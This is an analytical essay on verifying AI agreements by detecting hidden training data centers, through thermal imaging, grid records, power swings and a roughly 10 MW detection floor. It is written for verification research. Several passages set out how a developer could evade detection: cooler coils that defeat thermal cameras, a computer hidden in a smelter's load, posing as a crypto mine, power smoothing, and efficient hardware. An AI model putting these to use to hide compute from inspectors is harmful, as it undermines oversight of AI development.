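In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a HotSat-1 image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to SatVu, heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. SatVu didn't name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points to the Riot Platforms mine, which uses about 700 MW, and concludes that the image was most likely taken in 2023.

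That is plausible for a site of this size, but the account comes from a company that sells such images. SatVu did not derive a power figure from the image, and Space.com supplied the 700 MW figure for the mine. Bitcoin miners use specialized digital chips instead of GPUs, so Rockdale illustrates that a site can have a thermal signature without GPUs. It also illustrates that a bitcoin mine has the same kind of signature as an AI data center.

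SatVu also claims it can detect when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. It made this claim in January 2026, when it had no working satellite. HotSat-2 now makes it possible to test the claim, ideally at sites where someone independent knows the start date.

Ordinary aerial photographs of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis couldn't easily show which were running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that opposed the turbines, commissioned a flight with a thermal camera. It found 33 of them emitting heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. The images were good evidence that nearly all the turbines were running at the time, but they didn't show how much electricity the turbines produced or what the computers were doing with it.

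Turbines are also much easier to detect in thermal images than cooling units, because a simple gas turbine turns roughly a third of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases most of the rest as exhaust at several hundred degrees. According to Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), the site was already receiving power from the grid when xAI began to remove the temporary turbines in May 2025. The computers kept running while these turbines, the hottest objects on the site, were removed.

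Journalists later used the same method at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes drone footage from late January 2026 that shows turbines running, although they had no state permit. In both cases the investigators already knew which site to film.

### Measuring data-center heat from orbit

*The data heat island effect*, a preprint by Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026), is the most widely reported attempt to measure data-center heat from orbit. They compared land surface temperatures around thousands of data centers before and after the sites began operating, and estimated an average rise of 2°C. If waste heat had caused this rise, even coarse satellite data could reveal a working data center.

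The temperature data probably didn't measure heat from the computers themselves. Judge (2026), an analyst at Uptime Institute, writes in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that the data had 500-meter pixels and that most of the sites were facilities of about 10–20 MW that predate the AI boom. He argues that concrete roofs and parking lots could explain the warming on their own.

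The blogger Andy Masley calculated that 25,000 square meters of roofs and pavement, if 20°C warmer than the grass they replace, would raise the average temperature of a 500-meter pixel by 2°C. He also checked whether waste heat from a 100 MW data center, far larger than most in the study, could explain the roughly 1.5°C of warming that the preprint reports out to 1.6 kilometers. Spreading all 100 MW over a circle of that radius would give the ground 12.5 watts per square meter. Keeping the ground 1.5°C warmer would take at least 15, because a surface loses at least 10 watts per square meter for every degree it warms. Masley expects only 2–5% of the heat to reach the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

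The critics have trouble explaining why the temperature jumped when the data centers opened, since construction should have caused a more gradual rise. Masley first suggested that builders finish the roofs late, then withdrew this after readers objected, and now calls the pattern a mystery. The roofs may also matter less than he assumed, because data halls often have pale roofs that reflect sunlight, as the Federation of American Scientists study notes. But waste heat doesn't explain a sudden jump well either, because operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years. The recorded opening dates may be unreliable. The arithmetic still points strongly to construction rather than computing as the cause. If so, the temperature would have risen by much the same 2°C with all the servers switched off.

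Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison used Landsat 8 to study one data center, QTS Atlanta 1. Their poster is on the website of HAQAST, a NASA-supported research team. The building looks warmer than its surroundings in images from the first half of 2022. Friedland and Holloway describe the work as exploratory, and they didn't compare the building with a warehouse of the same size, so they can't separate the servers' heat from the roof's. No published study seems to derive a data center's power from thermal images.

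Combining thermal and ordinary images would be more promising. Epoch AI's fan counts give a site's cooling capacity, and a thermal image could show which cooling units are running. But operators often run all their fans slowly instead of half of them at full speed, because two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed while using about a quarter of the electricity. Every unit would then be slightly warm, and counting the warm ones would overestimate the load.

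### What changes with the hardware

The amount of heat to remove depends only on the power the site uses. If a photonic computer, with its lasers and converters, used 10 MW, the site would need the same 830 cubic meters of air a second as in the earlier example, or up to 360 tonnes of water a day.

The heat per square meter can vary widely, however. Hardware that gave off little heat per rack could spread 10 MW over a hall of 50,000 square meters. That is 200 watts per square meter, a fifth of the intensity of midday sunlight, and a thermal image might show no hot spots.

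The temperature at which the heat leaves can change too. Chips that tolerate hot cooling water allow hotter outdoor coils, which are easy to see on a cold night. Even when hardware has to stay cold, its refrigerators, including those of cryogenic plants, must release heat at a temperature above the outside air's.

A designer who wanted to avoid detection by thermal cameras could use larger coils and more air. If the air warmed by 2°C instead of 10°C, the coils could be only a few degrees warmer than their surroundings. That would be close to the detection limit of HotSat-1, which could distinguish differences of about 2°C, according to ESA's *New Announcement of Opportunity offers thermal infrared imaging from HotSat-1* (2024). But the fans would have to move five times as much air, and the additional equipment would be easier to spot in ordinary images. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser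 concluded in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that heat released into moving water may leave no usable signal at the surface.

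## What electrical demand reveals about a site's work and hardware

A data center that releases its heat into a river still needs electricity. If it comes from the public grid, the utility knows how much power the site requested, how much it uses and, with fast enough instruments, how its demand changes second by second. These records can show that a site probably does large-scale computing, and sometimes that it is training a model. They are a poor guide to how much computing it does, because the amount of computing per watt depends on the hardware.

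### Requests to connect to the grid

Developers usually have to request a large grid connection years before they need it, because the grid operator has to check whether its lines and power plants can support the load. A request discloses at least a location, an amount of power and a target date, often before any construction is visible in satellite images.

In Texas, though, the list of requests is now so long that it is a poor guide to what developers will build. The state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had received requests for 474 GW by late July 2026, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). That is more than five times the grid's record demand.

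Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) explains that companies only had to fill out an information form to join ERCOT's queue, and speculators joined without the money or permits to build anything. Other developers requested power at several places for a single project and planned to build at the best one. When the queue stood at 233 GW, requests for about 128 GW still lacked the studies ERCOT needs for its review, and only about 7.5 GW had connected to the grid, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*. An analyst who searched the queue for training sites would spend most of the time on projects that will never be built.

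Texas has been trying to screen out these requests. Senate Bill 6, signed in 2025, requires large customers to pay a $100,000 fee and disclose duplicate requests. They must also pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, accept being cut off in an emergency and prove that they control the site, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). ERCOT has begun to study large requests in batches, and only projects with land and financing can enter the first batch. Even so, the 250 to 300 projects that officials first expected to audit added up to 200 GW, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

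Governor Greg Abbott ordered this audit in August 2026 and paused new connections until it was complete. The questionnaire has more than 250 questions on topics such as cooling, water, on-site power and who controls the project. Inspectors under an AI agreement would want much of the same information, although none of the nine sections is specifically about processors. But developers supply the answers themselves, and ERCOT keeps individual answers confidential. Some developers had ignored the state's earlier surveys of water use, but 93% of companies had answered the audit by early November, according to Kern.

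### Size thresholds

ERCOT's batch studies cover projects of 75 MW or more, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). This is also the default threshold in Senate Bill 6. The audit covers 247 projects of at least 75 MW, as well as 214 smaller ones between 25 and 75 MW.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive set a much lower threshold, requiring data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use every year. It exempts sites that serve only defense or civil protection, so a secret government project could well be exempt.

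Both thresholds are in watts, so they apply to photonic or superconducting computers as much as to GPUs. But more efficient hardware can bring a site below them. A 100 MW site would fall below the Texas threshold if its hardware were only 1.4 times as efficient, but the hardware would have to be well over 100 times as efficient for the site to fall below the European one.

### Sites that generate their own electricity

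A site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process, though it may still have to register with the state's Public Utility Commission. *How to Catch a GPU* describes off-grid power as a relatively easy way to hide a site at any scale, which may attract less attention as governments encourage data centers to generate their own power.

This seems too pessimistic for large sites. A 100 MW site running on simple gas turbines would burn nearly 700,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day. It would need a pipeline as well as air permits, and its turbines would give off hot exhaust. In September 2026 Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. Two advocacy groups, in a report Kern cites, say the agency still sent out preliminary approvals within days for three gas plants that would power data centers. Abbott's press secretary replied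 that no permits had been approved. Whichever account is right, outsiders could follow these projects through the permit process.

The argument is stronger for small sites. A 1 MW computer could run on the kind of gas engine that many hospitals and factories own. A solar farm of perhaps 80 hectares, with batteries, could supply a steady 10 MW. It would be easy to see but would look like any other solar farm.

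### The load record

Once a site is running, the utility's meter records its average demand, typically every 15 minutes. A data center's demand stays high day and night, while an office building's rises in the morning and falls in the evening. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes searching utility records for this steady, high demand.

Demand is flat mostly for economic reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta manages power at a 150 MW site. According to the paper, the building and the chips cost far more than the electricity, so Meta tries to use all the power it can get. Owners of expensive photonic or analog machines would have the same reason to keep them busy. Demand isn't perfectly flat even at Meta, because cooling needs more power in summer, but cooling and other mechanical equipment account for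 only about a tenth of the planned load.

Many other customers have flat demand too, and there are more of them at smaller sizes:

| Constant load | H100s it could run | Other customers with similar demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | About 10,000 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | About 1,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
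| 100 kW | About 100 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or telecom equipment, of which the United States has millions |

Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell apart from AI data centers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. Miners often shut down when electricity is expensive, which a developer in the middle of a training run would rather not do. But a developer could accept a few interruptions to pass for a miner. Some mining companies have also converted their sites to AI work.

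A developer could hide an AI computer more easily by placing it at an existing industrial site than by disguising it as one. A large aluminum smelter can use 400 MW around the clock. If a 10 MW computer shared its grid connection, the smelter's recorded demand would rise by 2.5%, and the utility would probably attribute the increase to production. With hardware that needed only a tenth of the energy for the same work, that computer could do training that would otherwise require a 100 MW cluster.

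Analysts also need the utility's cooperation to get these records. An inspector might get them under an agreement, but a foreign intelligence agency would have to steal them. A government running the secret project would probably control the utility as well.

### Power swings during training

A site's power demand can fluctuate widely even when its 15-minute averages look flat. Most developers train large models synchronously, which means that each chip processes its own share of the data, and then all the chips exchange results before any of them starts the next step. The chips use much less power while they wait, and they all wait at about the same time, so the site's total demand repeatedly falls and recovers.

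In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (2025) report measurements from a large training job on H100 servers. They found that a GPU's power can be close to its design maximum during computation and close to idle during communication or while the system saves a copy of the model. Most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second). In the largest jobs, the swings can amount to tens or hundreds of megawatts.

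*EasyRider* reports that an H100's power draw drops by 80% within milliseconds when communication begins. In a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the GPUs alone use up to 14 MW. If they all paused together, the site's demand of about 31 MW would fall by 11 MW almost at once.

The pattern of power demand varies from job to job. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes short dips during synchronization, bursts of computation separated by brief idle periods, and a sustained square wave. Faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz can occur on top of these during the high-power phase.

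AI training and the electric arc furnaces that melt scrap steel both cause large, rapid swings in power demand. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) may therefore overstate the difference when it describes the size and speed of training's swings as unlike those of any earlier industrial load. However, a training run can repeat the same cycle for weeks, while an arc furnace fluctuates irregularly. Scientific simulations on supercomputers are harder to distinguish from training, because their processors also compute and communicate in step.

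A utility with fast instruments at the substation could easily record swings of 11 MW, and larger ones might be detectable from much farther away. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 MW. Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronized part of a large training load could be much larger than that. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) says that reports on grid disturbances have already linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz. The paper modeled the power demand because no measurements from the newest sites were public. Nobody seems to have tested whether an outsider could find an unknown training site from its effect on the grid.

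### Whether smoothing removes the swings

Utilities don't want these oscillations because they can damage generators and destabilize the grid. Developers can reduce them in several ways, such as giving the chips useless calculations to do while they wait. Choukse and colleagues built software that does this, and it slowed training by less than 5%. Meta uses a similar program at its 150 MW site. Ardestani and colleagues report that it "completely mitigated" the pulses from training, that it reduced performance by less than 3%, and that engineers can turn it on with a single setting. Meta's routine rack readings are averages over one second, though, so ripples of 5 to 30 hertz wouldn't show up in them.

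Nvidia's GB200 chips have built-in power smoothing. The operator can limit how fast a chip's power rises and falls, set a minimum power level, and choose how long the chip stays at that level after its work stops. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of the chip's design power increased energy use by 10.5%. The minimum can't be set above 90%, and brief peaks can still reach 110%, which leaves a range of at least 20% of the design power. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, this feature alone wouldn't be enough.

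Batteries or capacitors in the racks can smooth demand better without wasting much energy, by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they compute. With the system *EasyRider* proposes, a rack's power use could fall by 80% in an instant while the power drawn from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds.

Smoothing can hide most of the power swings from an observer on the grid side of the equipment. An inspector who measured power inside the building, between the batteries and the chips, could still see them. Developers have good reason to smooth their demand even if they have nothing to hide, because utilities can require it as a condition of connection. A steady load is therefore very weak evidence against synchronized computing, although strong periodic swings are good evidence for it.

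### Whether other hardware would produce the swings

The swings are a result of the training method more than of the chip. Any processors that train in lockstep will have to wait for each other, and *EasyRider* describes the same cycle for Google's TPUs as for GPUs. The size of the swing is roughly:

power swing = number of processors × (power while computing − power while waiting)

There don't seem to be any published measurements of power swings in photonic or analog processors during large training runs. A photonic processor would probably have smaller swings if its lasers and temperature controls stayed on during communication. Analog chips that use almost nothing while idle could have swings close to their full power, though that power might be low. In a superconducting computer, most of the electricity goes to a refrigerator that responds slowly, so the site's demand might barely change.

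Identifying the hardware from the shape of the swings in power demand would require reference recordings from each type of machine, and smoothing would distort the shape anyway. The developer can also use asynchronous training, in which chips don't wait for each other at every step. This avoids the shared rhythm in their power use, but Choukse and colleagues note that it can make the model less accurate or slow its progress.

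### Why watts don't convert into computing

To estimate a site's computing capacity from a correct measurement of its power, an observer needs to know how much computing its hardware can do per watt. Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a data center contains, so it infers them from the owner and the opening date. For a Google site running in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two recent TPU generations. For a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, and multiplies that number by the chips' specified top speed.

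Even among ordinary digital chips, the answer changes quickly. Google's site in Omaha has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. These are averages over old and new buildings, so they understate the change. Subtracting each total from the next gives the capacity that each building adds:

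| Building | Opening date | IT power | H100-equivalents added | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

If the projection is right, the fifth building will have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power. An analyst who estimated the fifth building's capacity from its power, using the first building's ratio, would get a figure ten times too low, even though both contain Google's own digital chips. The figures depend on Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips Google installs. They also compare the chips' theoretical top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so the gain in actual training could be smaller.

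Ardestani and colleagues compare chips by expected training performance instead. According to their planning figures, 150 MW could support 108,000 H100s, or 86,000 GB200 chips, one generation newer, that together would train 1.9 times as fast. The number of chips also depends on the power limit the operator sets. The figure of 86,000 assumes a limit of 960 watts per chip, and at the full 1,200 watts the same 150 MW could support only 74,000.

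Unfamiliar hardware could cause a much larger error. Suppose a site also used 237 MW of IT power, but its machines did 25 times as much computing per watt as Omaha's current average. An observer who assumed ordinary chips would estimate 199,000 H100-equivalents, when the real capacity was about 5 million.

The same error at a smaller site could be more serious, because it might lead the observer to dismiss the site. With the better hardware, 199,000 H100-equivalents would need only 9.5 MW, from which the observer would estimate about 8,000. Two of the proposed agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP. If each H100-equivalent achieved 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 8,000 of them would take about ten years to reach that limit, and the observer might reasonably conclude that the site was no threat. The actual machines would reach the limit in less than five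 months.

Measuring power more accurately would do little to improve an estimate of a site's computing, because most of the error comes from not knowing the hardware. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4, while the uncertainty about hardware is a factor of 25. An observer can still estimate the least computing a site is likely to do by assuming that it runs at full power on the oldest chips anyone would plausibly install. To estimate the most it could do, the observer would need to know the best hardware anyone could have built, including hardware that nobody has announced.

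## Tests of the smallest facility that can be detected

Smaller sites are harder to find, and each method has a detection floor, the facility power below which it no longer reliably finds or recognizes a site. For satellite images, the only public figure from a test is about 10 MW.

### The test behind the 10 MW figure

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published Data Center Classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a site is a data center. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, report its results in *How to Catch a GPU*. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample. It missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

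Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 MW, so the program's true miss rate for those sites is hard to judge. If it recognized 10 out of 10, the rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), compared with 3% if it recognized 100 out of 100. Four misses are also weak evidence, since a program that recognized half of all small sites would miss four in a row about one time in 16.

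The sample also seems to have had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's actual detection limit could be anywhere in that range. It could even be above 10 MW if the smallest site the program recognized was much larger than that.

The paper also doesn't give a false positive rate, the share of other buildings that the program wrongly labels as data centers. A program that labeled every building a data center would correctly identify all the data centers above 10 MW. Clymer's program didn't do that, since it rejected four real data centers, but anyone searching with it would need to know how often it labels a warehouse or a hospital as a data center.

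The 10 MW figure is also imprecise. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the power of 10,000 H100s, but at 10.2 kW for a machine with eight chips, 10,000 chips draw up to 12.75 MW of IT power, or about 15 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. This discrepancy is small compared with the gap in the sample.

### Why the cooling stops standing out

Koopmanschap and Barten think the program failed on small sites because the cooling equipment there looks ordinary. They compare facilities of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, which they estimate use about 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW. They look for what they call the enforcement breaking point, the size at which a method of enforcing an agreement stops working.

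A 10 MW facility can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs the cooling equipment of a much larger building, such as a tall row of cooling towers on the ground. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000 square meter building is therefore unusual.

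The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, almost all of them in the smaller group, so 3% of that group is still more than 150,000 buildings with towers. Most of these presumably have a compact unit on the roof. Because the presence of a tower is weak evidence, an analyst would have to go by the size of the towers.

Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW facilities use air-cooled chillers rather than cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad, and one or two large ones can remove all the heat. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same machines. Central chillers serve only 3% of American commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space.

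A 100 kW facility fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has two to six small cooling units that release their heat through outdoor condensers. Similar packaged air conditioners serve 43% of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a facility of this size has no distinctive feature on the outside.

Other methods don't obviously do better at these sizes. Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail, but they still capture only its exterior. Electricity records don't easily distinguish a small site from the many ordinary customers with equally steady demand. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from the machines have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. Informants and paperwork don't depend on the cooling equipment, but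 a small site has fewer employees and leaves fewer records.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are "mostly detectable" and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They think deliberate concealment would raise the minimum detectable size, so that nobody could fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Recognizing a site and searching a country

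A classifier works on images of places that someone has already picked out. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes how a Harvard team mapped 403 hyperscale data centers, also starting from a list of candidate facilities. The team checked each candidate in high-resolution aerial and satellite images, looking at the building's shape, the campus layout and the electrical equipment nearby, and excluded or flagged those that didn't fit. Finding the same 403 sites without the list would have taken much more work.

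Detection is difficult mostly because hidden data centers are rare among the buildings being searched. Suppose an agency has narrowed a country down to 100,000 candidate buildings, ten of which are hidden AI data centers. Its program flags all ten, but also flags 1% of the others. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so a flagged building has only about a 1% chance of being a hidden data center.

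A government could handle a thousand false alarms. If an analyst needed a day to check each one, the work would take one person between four and five years, or a team of ten about six months. The bigger problem is whether a closer look can confirm or rule out a candidate. It probably can when the building has 10 MW of cooling equipment, but at 1 MW a sharper image would still show only a chiller on a roof. There would also be many more candidates at 1 MW, and the program would probably make more mistakes on them. With a million candidates and a false positive rate of 5%, the agency would have 50,000 false alarms.

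Other kinds of facility are also rare among the places searched. *Solar Power Plant Detection on Multi-Spectral Satellite Imagery using Weakly-Supervised CNN* (2017) describes a test on Landsat 8 images, divided into squares 480 meters wide. Of the test squares, 105 contained a solar plant and 802,666 did not. A 1% false positive rate would have produced about 8,000 false alarms. To have no more false alarms than real plants, a program could be wrong about only one empty square in 7,600. Solar plants are a relatively easy target, because they have to be outdoors and look like little else. The data set left out plants of 5 MW or less because people labeling the images couldn't reliably see them at Landsat's resolution. Sharper images would lower that limit, but they would help less with small data centers, whose equipment looks like that of other buildings even in a clear picture.

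Ordinary data centers would also cause false alarms, since a program could correctly identify thousands of them without finding any secret training. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kW. They thought the first range was probably too low because it left out many company-owned and Chinese sites. They estimated that only about 140 were above 100 MW. An inspector could check a list that short by hand, although it must be longer now.

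A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If a test of electricity records also had a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag only ten of the 1,000 buildings that the first test wrongly flagged. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, which seems optimistic. A cold-storage warehouse has large cooling units and uses electricity around the clock, so both tests would tend to flag it.

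Buying images of a whole country is also expensive. The Federation of American Scientists study gives commercial prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Covering India's 3.3 million square kilometers once would cost about $50 million at the lowest price, and the cheapest images may not be sharp enough to show chillers. A nonprofit couldn't pay that, but a large government could, and it might already have the images from its own satellites.

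The 10 MW figure could therefore be too high or too low. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single open study, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. For an outsider searching a country from scratch, the smallest detectable site is probably larger than 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists study mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centers and lack the usual signs. The test makes it plausible that a program can recognize a 10 MW data center in a picture of the right place, but it doesn't show that a program could find every such site in a country.

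### How much computing fits under the floor

Because newer chips do more computing per watt, the amount of computing that fits under a 10 MW floor keeps growing. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for two American sites, including the planned site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* projects that this site will have 4.6 million H100-equivalents on 2.2 GW. The last column assumes that each H100-equivalent achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in training.

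| Hardware | H100-equivalents in 10 MW | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, at Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure | 10,000 | 29 days |
| Google Omaha, average in September 2026 | 8,400 | 34 days |
| Doña Ana County, projection for late 2028 | 20,900 | 14 days |
| Google Omaha, fifth building, projection for July 2028 | 50,800 | 6 days |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the Omaha figures are for IT power and all of Epoch AI's figures use the chips' theoretical top speeds. But if the projections are roughly right, a site at the detection floor in 2028 could do about five times as much computing as one full of H100s, without any photonic or superconducting hardware.

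Several proposed agreements set limits that a site of this size could break quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with numerical limits. One bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and another bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would reach in three days. The second also requires monitoring of clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kW, one five-hundredth of the 10 MW detection floor, so inspectors could not enforce that rule by looking for buildings.

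A third proposal bans clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s. That is the combined peak speed of 10,000 H100s, which is also about the smallest cluster that satellite images can reveal. With the hardware Epoch AI projects for Omaha's fifth building, a cluster of that speed would need only about 2 MW. An agreement that relied on satellite images would have to lower its power threshold every few years to keep the same limit on computing, and the threshold would soon be too low for the images to help.

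Counting chips directly gives a limit in units of computing. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of the rest could be traced too, and they treat the remainder, on the order of a million chips, as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is about a hundred times the 10,000 chips in the smallest facility that satellites can detect, so chip records are a much coarser check on any one site. They would also leave out any processor that the people counting didn't know existed.

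The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made a similar estimate for its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. A reader quotes it in the comments under *Additional research for Plan A*. The group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that someone finds them later. The group stresses that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Even with the hardware projected for Omaha's fifth building, that many H100-equivalents in one place would need about 300 MW, thirty times the satellite floor.

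### Hardware that gives off less heat per square meter

The 10 MW floor also depends on how tightly the owner packs the machines. Ten megawatts in a 2,000 square meter building is 5 kW per square meter, and the cooling towers stand out because the building is so small. Density varies between real sites, and the developer of the Ajman data center announced 100 MW on a footprint of 100,000 square meters, or only 1 kW per square meter.

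If new hardware gave off less than about 540 watts per square meter, a 10 MW site would need more than 18,500 square meters. That would put it among large buildings, 43% of which have a cooling tower, so its towers would be just as big but would no longer look out of place. At 100 to 200 watts per square meter, not far from what a busy office needs, ordinary rooftop air conditioners could cool the site. The cooling would still be visible, but an analyst would have no particular reason to notice it.

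The building would be harder to miss. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) used a statistical model to estimate the power capacity of American data centers for which no figure was available. Floor area was by far the most important input, and the model explained about 77% of the variation in capacity. Such a model would overestimate the power capacity of a hall of widely spaced machines that give off little heat, so an analyst who relied on floor area would take the site more seriously than it deserved.

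This problem may not be limited to exotic processors. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet the AI chips in one of them can probably use more than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say whether Clymer's sample included any such buildings. If it didn't, his result applies only to data centers with conspicuous cooling.

The smallest detectable facility using sparse hardware probably draws between 10 and 100 MW. At 540 watts per square meter, a 100 MW site would need 185,000 square meters of floor space, about 26 football fields. It would also need a 100 MW electricity supply and probably rows of backup generators, even if each machine gave off little heat. A 20 MW site would need a fifth as much floor space, power and backup generation, and from above it could be mistaken for a distribution center with a somewhat large substation.

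## How efficient hardware must be to hide a training run

A training run that needs 250 MW on Nvidia H100s would fit under a 10 MW detection floor if the hardware were 25 times as energy-efficient. That factor is the break-even multiplier, the efficiency multiplier at which a given run falls to the floor:

break-even multiplier = facility power on the baseline hardware ÷ detection floor

The 250 MW is hard to estimate. It depends on how much computation the run takes, how long it lasts and how well the developer uses the chips, and developers of the largest models rarely publish these figures.

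### From FLOP to megawatts

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To do that much computation in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a cluster has to achieve 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

If each H100 achieves 35% of its 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the run needs about 167,000 of them. Each chip and its share of the server draw 1.25 kW, which a PUE of 1.2 raises to roughly 1.5 kW at the site's meter, so the facility draws about 250 MW.

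To repeat the calculation for other hardware, an analyst needs its PUE and its energy efficiency in training:

achieved FLOP per joule = peak FLOP/s × utilization ÷ IT power

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves during training. It matters because makers of new processors usually advertise the peak. Suppose a processor had 100 times the H100's peak FLOP per joule but achieved only 7% of its peak speed while drawing full power the whole time. Its efficiency multiplier would be 20, not 100.

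### Checking the 250 MW

At 250 MW, a 100-day run uses 600 GWh. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took only 310 GWh, based on 246 million H100-hours. Each chip draws at most 700 watts, which Epoch multiplies by 2.03 for the other computing equipment and by 1.2 for PUE to get a peak of 1.7 kW per chip. Clusters typically draw about three quarters of their peak power during training, so the average is 1.28 kW per chip.

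Over 100 days, 310 GWh is an average of 129 MW, about half the baseline. Most of the gap comes from the speed of the chips. Doing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours requires 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s from each chip, or 57% of its 16-bit peak, which would be unusually high. This speed is less surprising if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast, because utilization would then be only 29%. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. But it based its figures for Grok 4 on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, so the FLOP or the chip-hours could also be wrong.

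The 100-day length is also an assumption. xAI's Colossus site had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW in March 2025, according to Epoch AI. If xAI had used all of those chips to train Grok 4, the run's 246 million chip-hours would have taken 51 days, at an average of about 250 MW. The lower energy estimate is therefore compatible with a 250 MW run that lasted about 51 days.

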